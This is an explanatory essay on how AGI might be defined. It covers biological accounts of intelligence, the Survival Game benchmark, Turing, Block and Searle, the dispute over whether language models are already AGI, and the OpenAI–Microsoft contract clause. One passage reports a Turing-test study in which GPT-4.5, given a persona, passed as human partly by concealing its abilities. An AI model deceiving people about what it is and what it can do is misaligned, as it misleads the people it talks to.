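Other researchers accept that intelligence grew out of staying alive and conclude that machines should be vulnerable too. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots made of soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout. Such a robot would sense its own condition and act to preserve it, so events would be good or bad for the robot and not only for its owner. The designers would still decide which conditions it should preserve, but that may not disqualify it, since the conditions humans must preserve came from natural selection and not from their own choice.

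Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes staying alive in terms of probability. A living thing can survive in only a small range of conditions, so it must avoid observations that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind, as being out of water is for a fish. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln p(*o*), which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. An organism can't calculate this directly. According to the theory, it reduces a related quantity, free energy:

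F = −ln p(*o*) + D,

where D is zero or more and measures how far its beliefs about the causes of *o* are from the best possible ones. Learning reduces D, and acting changes *o*.

A common objection is that a creature that minimizes surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that people expect to be fed, so a dark room without food soon becomes very surprising. This works only because the creature's model of the world already contains its needs. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston et al., 2022) defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for one's own model of the world. Machines could meet this definition, but it may be too broad, since almost anything that lasts can be described as keeping itself in its expected states. A definition of AGI would still need a threshold.

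Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that life was computation from the start. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine able to build copies of itself needs instructions that it both follows and copies, before anyone knew that DNA has this double role.

In an experiment the book describes, Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with thousands of short strings of random bytes. They repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result as a program and separated them again. Although the experiment had no goal or reward, strings that copied themselves appeared after millions of these encounters and took over. Agüera y Arcas treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future, which living things have needed from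 the beginning. He sees language models as a continuation of the same process.

Roli and colleagues had already answered experiments of this kind. They pointed out that in Avida, an older simulation of evolution, digital organisms can start to use a new food source only because the programmers gave it the property of being food. But bacteria, too, can digest only what chemistry allows. Anyone claiming a difference in principle would have to explain why the rules of chemistry leave room for real novelty and the rules of a computer don't.

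### The Survival Game

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of intelligence based on natural selection, called the Survival Game. In the paper's analogy, the members of a species queue outside a room. Each one goes in, answers a question and vanishes if the answer is wrong. The species survives if any member answers correctly before the queue runs out. In the test, a system's intelligence at a task depends on how many times it fails before it succeeds, and on how much this number varies from case to case.

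The levels depend on how quickly high numbers of failures become rare. Suppose the chance of exactly *x* failures is proportional to *x*^(−α). Then 100 failures are about 50 times rarer than ten if α is 1.7, and 1,000 times rarer if α is 3. The average is a sum of terms proportional to *x*^(1−α), so it is finite only if α is above 2. The variance depends on terms proportional to *x*^(2−α), so it is finite only if α is above 3.

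| Level | α | Average failures | Variance | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Up to 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Nearly all the models tested on images, search, recommendations and language |
| Capable | 2 to 3 | Finite | Infinite | A basic neural network reading handwritten digits |
| Autonomous | Above 3 | Finite | Finite | A network designed for images comes close on the same digits |

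The language models, which had at most 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), came near the Capable level in coding. Because larger models did better, Zhan and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need 10^18 parameters to reach the Autonomous level in mathematics, law or coding, and 10^26 for general text. If chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, the smaller model would be possible in about 30 years and the larger in about 70.

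These forecasts deserve little weight. A model with 10^26 parameters would be more than a quadrillion times larger than the largest model used to fit the trend. The language scores also measure failure only indirectly. Zhan and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a human-written answer and counted every word it ranked above the person's actual next word as a failure, even if that word was a good synonym. They assumed that this count rises in proportion to real failures, but said they had not yet verified it.

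The method probably explains the oddest result, that the models did worse at primary-school sums than at competition mathematics. A model had to give the final number for a sum straight away, but it only had to continue a worked solution to a competition problem one word at a time.

Like the biological view, the Survival Game involves trial and error, and one could use it to score the homeostat. If one setting in four always worked, a random search would fail three times on average, with a variance of 12. Both are finite, so the homeostat would count as Autonomous at its task even though it searches blindly, and Zhan and colleagues regard blind search as the opposite of intelligence.

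The two have little else in common. The researchers choose the task and know the right answer, and a model that never succeeds is no worse off, so nothing in the game is an essential variable. Zhan and colleagues would call a system an AGI if it were Autonomous in at least every basic human task. This is a performance standard like those from psychology, but with an unusual scoring method.

### Bacteria and theorems

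Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, but hardly anyone would call them generally intelligent. Defenders of the biological view can reply that being alive is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Roli and colleagues give humans, other mammals and birds as examples of general intelligence, and cite crows that solve problems in several steps. But then something other than survival must distinguish a crow from a bacterium. The likely candidates are the range of problems each can handle and how quickly each learns, and other definitions use these criteria without requiring the system to be alive.

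AI systems present the opposite difficulty. They have no needs, yet in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This counts directly against Roli and colleagues, who used mathematics as evidence for their view. They accept that a finished proof is deductive, so a program that only checked proofs would not contradict them. But they deny that an algorithm could have the insight that leads to a proof, and these systems found the proofs themselves.

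A defender of the biological view can point out that people chose many of the problems and that the systems had learned from the writings of living people. Both are also true of a doctoral student. The student has a life outside mathematics and could decide to give up the subject, but this greater independence doesn't make the student better at finding proofs. Xu replies more generally that a definition of intelligence must deliberately leave out biological detail because it has to cover humans, animals, groups and possibly aliens. The two sides disagree about whether being alive is only a detail. On the present evidence, the biological view explains what it is to have goals of one's own better than it explains what it is to be good at reaching them.

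A weaker requirement is that the system must act. An essay published by Big Think argues that general intelligence won't arise in systems that only receive data, because learning cause and effect requires interfering with things and seeing what changes. A machine can do this without being alive. The models that play ARC-AGI-3 already learn its rules by trying things.

The full biological view would demand more, though how much more depends on the version:

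| Version | What a machine would need | Possible with an ordinary computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Variables to keep within limits, and a way to change its behaviour when it fails | Yes |
| Man and Damasio | A body that it can lose, and signals from that body that guide what it does | Probably |
| Active inference | A model that includes its own needs, and actions that meet them | Yes |
| Agüera y Arcas | The ability to predict and influence its own future | Yes |
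| Froese and Ziemke | Continual production of its own identity, and conduct suited to preserving it | Doubtful |
| Roli and colleagues | Parts that make and repair one another, and behaviour that no algorithm could produce | No |

Suppose that Deskhand's owner gave it a bank account, charged it for electricity and promised to scrap it when the money ran out. The balance would then be an essential variable. If Deskhand changed its way of working whenever the balance fell too low, its behaviour would be adaptive by Ashby's definition, though its results on the 1,000 office tasks might not change. Froese and Ziemke could object that the owner had imposed the condition and that Deskhand still didn't produce itself.

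Roli and colleagues leave open the possibility of AGI in machines built from living cells, but warn that a system that really chose its own goals might be impossible to control, so few owners would want one. They also accept that observers may be unable to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates it. They defend their account by arguing that it explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but anyone using it to identify an AGI would have to inspect how the machine was made and disregard everything it could do.

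## Philosophy: is behaving intelligently enough?

In contrast to the biological approach, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine only by what it does, not by its materials or origins. Many definitions of AGI follow him, including Google DeepMind's levels, which grade performance regardless of the process behind it. The best-known objections come from philosophers who imagined machines that behave perfectly but understand nothing. The argument now concerns real machines too, because several researchers have said that existing language models are generally intelligent.

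### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked "Can machines think?" but refused to define the question's terms. He wrote that if common usage settles what "think" means, the question should be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator has to decide which is which, while the man tries to pass for the woman and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

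Typing hides the machine's looks and voice but allows questions on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, as a person might.

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to a machine that thought differently from a person. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Turing called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Failure would therefore be only weak evidence against a machine, even though success would count in its favour.

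### GPT-4.5 passes

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported an online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) then used Turing's three-party arrangement, with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers as participants. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time.

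| System | Told to adopt a persona? | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, usually replied in fewer than five words, left out full stops and did not know much about the world, interrogators judged it human more often than the people it competed with. The model won partly by hiding what it could do. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it had not known something also tended to be right.

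Few interrogators tested intelligence in Turing's sense. Small talk featured in 61% of games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a system is, not how intelligent. They don't think superficial tricks explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person to win each game. But the two GPT-4.5 rows describe the same model with different instructions, so if passing this test were the definition of AGI, adding a paragraph about a shy teenager to the instructions would have made GPT-4.5 an AGI.

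### A machine that looks up its answers

A harder test, with experts asking questions for hours, would avoid some of these problems. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no test of conversation, however hard, could be enough. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. Their machine searches this list for a conversation that starts the same way as the current one, then types its next line. The machine would talk as well as the programmers, but all the intelligence in its replies would come from them.

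Nobody could build the full list. Suppose the judge can sensibly type any of 10,000 messages at each turn. If the judge has four turns, the list needs about 10^16 stored replies. With 20 turns, it needs about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the same argument in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and he says the table's size doesn't matter. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour even in principle, being intelligent can't simply mean producing that behaviour. This seems correct, but it has little bearing on machines that exist. No existing machine can hold such a table, so a machine that keeps up a long and varied conversation must be working out its replies in some other way. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system that produces the right behaviour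 can be small enough to build, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

Small lookup tables are a practical problem, though. A machine could pass the 1,000-task battery used for Deskhand with 1,000 stored answers if its developers had seen the tasks beforehand. Block's argument therefore gives evaluators a good reason to use new problems, as Chollet does, even if they don't care what "intelligent" means.

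### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no program is enough for understanding. Block's example, published a year later, shows the narrower point that one kind of program would not be intelligent.

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people infer that he didn't, and Schank's program could make similar inferences. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories and has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

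Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer following the same rules does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

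A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't quite follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, so a man who knows no Chinese might contain a system that does. Searle finds that absurd, because such a system would know only which squiggle follows which. This objection seems to assume that the system doesn't understand Chinese, though Searle 
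accuses his opponents of assuming their own conclusion.

Even if Searle is right, he has not shown that AGI is impossible, because strong AI means having a mind, while AGI, on most definitions, is a level of ability. Searle grants the ability from the start, since the man in the room answers perfectly. A machine could do every mental job as well as a person without being strong AI in Searle's sense. A program that truly understood restaurant stories but could do nothing else would be strong AI but not AGI. Searle also counted the brain as a machine, so he accepted that machines can think and denied only that running a program is enough.

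### The case that AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer although later ones are far better. They described the models as general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and ability to follow new instructions.

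Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on the last. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate, and ask for more examples. Earlier systems did only the tasks their engineers had planned, whereas these newer ones could attempt any task someone could describe.

This claim is about breadth and requires little depth. GPT-4, which came out that year, later received an AGI Score of only 27%. The critic Gary Marcus rejected the claim a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He had already said that such models "have no actual idea what they are saying or doing".

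Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide such criticisms into two kinds. An empirical criticism is a prediction that a method won't work, and a system that passes a good test refutes it. A prescriptive criticism is a requirement that a system work in a certain way, however well it performs. They reject the second kind because they think anyone who finds a test insufficient should improve it. A small table of answers would fail an improved test, but Block's unlimited table would still pass.

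On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary that made a stronger claim, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Its authors, all at the University of California San Diego, were Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test study. They concluded that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists four requirements that they reject as confusions:

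- **Perfection.** People make mistakes even in their own specialities.
- **Universality.** No one can do every mental task, and no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus does.
- **Similarity to humans.** The brain is only one way to build an intelligent system.
- **Superintelligence.** A system need not exceed people to be as general as they are.

They also reject tests of speed or profit, which they regard as possible results of intelligence. Their own standard is enough breadth and depth of mental ability. They explain "enough" through clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. They think any exact line between the two would be arbitrary.

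Their evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two, and did not require the third because few humans reach it. People routinely credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without examining how anyone's brain works. Chen sums up the conclusion as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

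They also answer objections one by one.

| Objection to language models | Answer from Chen and his co-authors |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen if things were different |
| They know only words | Language holds a great deal of compressed knowledge about reality |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio |
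| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent |
| They state falsehoods confidently | People do too, because of false memories and biases |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years plays as well as one who took one |

The chess answer works if intelligence means skill, but under Chollet's definition, the person who reached that level in one year is more intelligent, other things being equal.

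### Whether they lowered the bar

Chen and his co-authors begin with an informal definition, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they later dismiss requiring a body as biased towards humans, even though their definition is based on humans and some human tasks involve controlling a body. A standard of "sufficient breadth and depth" is also easier to satisfy than "almost all". Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories, an ability that almost every human task eventually requires.

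A reader quoted on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complains that the comparison is unfair in another way. The commentary excuses models from matching physicists at physics because no human has mastered every subject, but models have memory and computing power that no human has. The reader compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The extra resources would matter if we were comparing efficiency, but they don't make the comparison unfair if we only want to know what a system can do.

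The best-known reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that recent authors have replaced this with good scores on tests. They are partly right about the history. Gubrud's 1997 definition, for instance, required much more than passing exams. But they also cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula scores an agent only on its behaviour and so can't support their other complaint, that behaviour is not enough.

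People have also raised the bar for intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports Douglas Hofstadter's view that whenever a machine acquires a supposedly human ability, we decide that the ability was merely mechanical. Past changes in either direction don't establish where the bar should be.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their reply partly on factual claims. They say that models have no lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set up and check their work. They also play down AI proofs of open problems in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques, and say some of the problems were more obscure than hard. That fairly described many results in early 2026, but not the proofs that AI systems found later that year.

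### The same answers by another route

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. This is useful evidence of a difference, but misplaced confidence is itself behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as ratings would have detected it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that comparing ratings alone is too narrow a test than that no behavioural test could be enough.

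Maudlin's argument about evidence is more careful. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had worked hard at making imitations. In the same way, he says, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine that engineers built to give good answers. This is reasonable, and psychologists have a similar worry about giving human tests to machines. It is a reason to ask for more evidence, but when another reader asked whether any performance would persuade him, Maudlin said no. That answer depends on what he means by "intelligent" rather than on evidence about machines.

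Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we do have one for language models, since engineers trained them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci would want evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for the models' behaviour.

This sets a condition that no machine could meet, because everything a machine does has a mechanistic explanation. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people wouldn't meet it either. Knowing how engineers trained a model also doesn't tell us how it solves a problem, just as knowing about natural selection doesn't tell us how a crow opens a box. Leon Bergen says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

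Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls the tests circular because developers build language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. He would say that a model behaves as if it knew the law, not that it knows the law. He makes an exception for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The exception should also cover proofs and any other work that someone can check without asking what the author had in mind, but it may not cover comforting a lonely person if that person wants somebody to care.

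### Learning, bodies and consciousness

A researcher interviewed in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) thinks the brain is special because it learns new things without forgetting old ones. Henry Molaison's case raises the question of whether an AGI must do the same, because he still did well on an IQ test after he lost the ability to form lasting memories. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do require lasting memory, and someone choosing a system to employ for a year would have good reason to agree with them.

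The argument over whether intelligence requires a body is partly about facts. Chen and his co-authors mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body, and that bodies matter because they let a mind respond to feedback from its surroundings. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, add that infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, and that this experience later supports abstract reasoning. They also regard intelligence as mainly collective, since even the best scientists depend on language, institutions and other people's work.

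If a body is necessary for understanding the physical world, models without one should make characteristic mistakes. A reader on Leiter Reports offers an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. A reader who works on computer vision replied that developers had added vision to language models late and integrated it badly, and expected them to fix the problem in one to three years. Better-labelled drawings from a model without a body would count against Smith's explanation, but not against the view, held by some biologists, that only a living thing can be intelligent.

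Consciousness is easier to set aside. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that no theory of consciousness would change how well a system does at any task, so it has no place in a definition of AGI. Asking the system whether it is conscious doesn't help either, because its answer depends on how its developers trained it. This is convincing as long as AGI means a level of ability. A system could be conscious or an AGI without being both. But consciousness matters a great deal to whether we could wrong a machine by how we treat it, and one reader on Leiter Reports thinks that is a main reason people care about human-like intelligence.

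### Which disputes are about facts

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask what would settle them if both sides knew everything about how the system behaves and works.

| Dispute | What would settle it | About |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike any they have seen? | New problems | Facts |
| Does having no body cause mistakes about the physical world? | Tests of systems with and without bodies | Facts |
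| Do models reach their answers as people do? | Varied tests, and study of what happens inside the model | Facts |
| Must an AGI reach its answers as people do? | A decision about what the term is for | The word |
| Must an AGI go on learning after training? | A decision about what the term is for | The word |
| How much breadth and depth is enough? | A decision about what the term is for | The word |
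| Does the system in Searle's room understand Chinese? | No agreed method | Neither, or both |

The last row is different because Searle thought he was arguing about a real property, not the meaning of a word. He thought that brains produce understanding and that the room lacks it. His opponents think either that the room has it or that there is nothing more to understanding than giving the right answers. More test results can't settle the disagreement, since Searle allowed the room perfect results. Defining "understand" more narrowly wouldn't settle it either, because people could ask the same question using a different word.

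Most of the dispute over the *Nature* commentary is less deep. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the commentary's title is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that general intelligence is not a single capacity, and predicts that machines will combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. Chen and his critics could accept both descriptions and still disagree about whether to say "AGI". For the three rows marked "the word", we can consult only how people use the term and what they need it to do, although Turing thought it absurd to settle a word's meaning by a poll.

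## A definition written into a contract: OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft used the term AGI to determine when Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. They started from OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

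OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could make this promise with a vague definition because it planned to work out the details case by case. Two companies dividing up billions of dollars need a more exact definition.

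### What the charter's definition leaves open

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to direct and check every step, however good its results are. The phrase doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, and most human employees are supervised too.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match", the usual standard in other definitions. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the charter as requiring work done "as well or better than a human", which would also count ties. Deskhand, the hypothetical office system, does at least as well as the median adult on 960 of its 1,000 tasks, but some of those results could be ties, which wouldn't count under the charter's wording. The charter also doesn't specify whether to compare quality, speed or cost. An employer might prefer a slightly worse translation at a hundredth of the price.

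"Humans" could mean average adults or people who do the job for a living. The second reading is more natural for paid work, since a system could outperform the average adult at dentistry and still be a poor dentist.

The definition does not mention minds or learning. A system could meet it without understanding anything, so Searle's argument does not affect it. Learning may still matter indirectly, because a system that cannot retain what it learned the day before will do badly in many jobs. It is less clear whether the definition requires physical skill. Mitchell reads "most" as leaving out physical work, but strictly, a system can fail at physical work only if all other work makes up more than half of the total, and whether it does depends on how one counts.

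Suppose the people on an island do 100 kinds of paid task and earn a total of $100 million a year in wages. One company offers them office software, and another offers a robot. Each product outperforms people at some of the tasks.

| Work | Kinds of task | Wages per year | What outperforms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 60 | $30 million | The software |
| Building and repairs | 20 | $40 million | The robot |
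| Nursing and care | 20 | $30 million | The robot |

The software covers 60% of the work if we count by tasks, so it is an AGI, while the robot covers 40% and is not. Counting by wages reverses the answers, because the software then covers 30% of the work and the robot 70%.

Neither method is stable. If a statistician divided building and repairs into 60 tasks instead of 20, the software would outperform people at 60 tasks out of 140, or 43%, and would no longer be an AGI by either count. Under the wage method, the robot could stop being an AGI because people started using it. Suppose the islanders put it to work and now pay $7 million instead of $70 million for the same building and care. The robot's share of what they spend on work falls from 70% to 19%, so it no longer qualifies. A contract could avoid this by specifying the wages of a particular year, but the charter doesn't.

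The charter also doesn't specify whether a system must actually do the work to "outperform" humans or only be able to do it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure economic performance without putting a system to work, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. If the island reserved nursing for people, the robot could still outperform them at work that accounts for 70% of wages, but it would be doing only 40%.

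OpenAI has not always used this definition. When it announced Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) described an AGI as a system that masters a field of study to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one human, like a combination of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". A page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote of AI "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out the word "most" and any mention of work. A system could meet one of these descriptions and fail another; the island's robot, for example, might never master a field of study.

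### From a board's decision to a profit figure

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. It uses the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (The Verge, 2026).

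OpenAI had the right to decide when a system met the definition. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened Musk's lawsuit against the company, states that the decision belonged to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and that Microsoft had no say. This probably seemed a small concession in 2019, when AGI looked remote, but it looked much larger once Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

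A later agreement, made in 2023, seems to have reduced that risk by adding a profit threshold. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, the agreement recognised AGI only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported on the documents in December 2024, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes its report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

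The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report a little differently, saying that the systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns, not just be capable of generating them. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual profits would have put AGI many years away. A test of ability could depend on a forecast, and somebody would have had to decide whose forecast to use.

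The figure makes more sense as a financial term than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped how much its early investors could earn, and under the reported test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could pay those investors the full amount. As a definition of AGI, the test could wrongly include a narrow system, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn a fortune. It could also exclude a real AGI, which might earn little if several companies had equally good ones and competed on price.

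### From a panel to a calendar

In October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its for-profit business, and the two renegotiated. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The verdict would affect three things:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
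- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to use models and products no longer depended on the verdict. They would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

These terms gave both companies an interest in whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Reuters reported a revenue share of about 20%, so OpenAI would save about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue if it had an AGI. The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer decide this alone, although only OpenAI could start the process. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what definition the experts would apply. The choice of experts might have decided the result, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, while Roli and colleagues think that no program on an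 ordinary computer can qualify.

The heads of both companies had already dismissed the term. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had spoken of "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested testing instead whether the world economy was growing at 10% a year. Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. This was a very large claim by the charter's definition, but it seems not to have affected the contract. OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

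The terms changed two months later. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the amendment of 27 April, under which Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

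That announcement doesn't contain the term AGI, so readers have to infer from those last words that the clause has ended. Willison did so the same day, as did the journalists Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are almost certainly right, because a payment that doesn't depend on technical progress can't stop when a machine becomes intelligent enough. Field adds that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

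| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | The contract; Musk's complaint for the board's role |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Not reported | Press reports of investor documents |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | Company statement |
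| April 2026 | No longer matters | Nobody | Company statement, as journalists read it |

Once a lot of money depended on the term AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft first agreed on an outside judge and then removed the term from their contract. OpenAI said the amendment brought "greater predictability", but the vagueness of AGI may not have been the main reason for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing agreement. The companies dropped the AGI clause as part of a wider deal over who could sell what.

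Other industries have also replaced vague conditions with ones that are easy to observe. Reuters cites catastrophe bonds, whose buyers agree to bear some of the losses from a disaster in return for payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what a bond covered. Such bonds now tend to depend on measurements such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies buying experimental drugs tie later payments to whether the regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

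A benchmark score isn't fully equivalent to a wind-speed trigger in an insurance contract, because OpenAI would have been training the system that had to reach the score, whereas an insurer can't influence the wind. A date avoids this problem, but it means the contract no longer tracks the arrival of AGI, which was the clause's original purpose. Even if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that is an AGI by anyone's definition, Microsoft will still have its licence for four more years.

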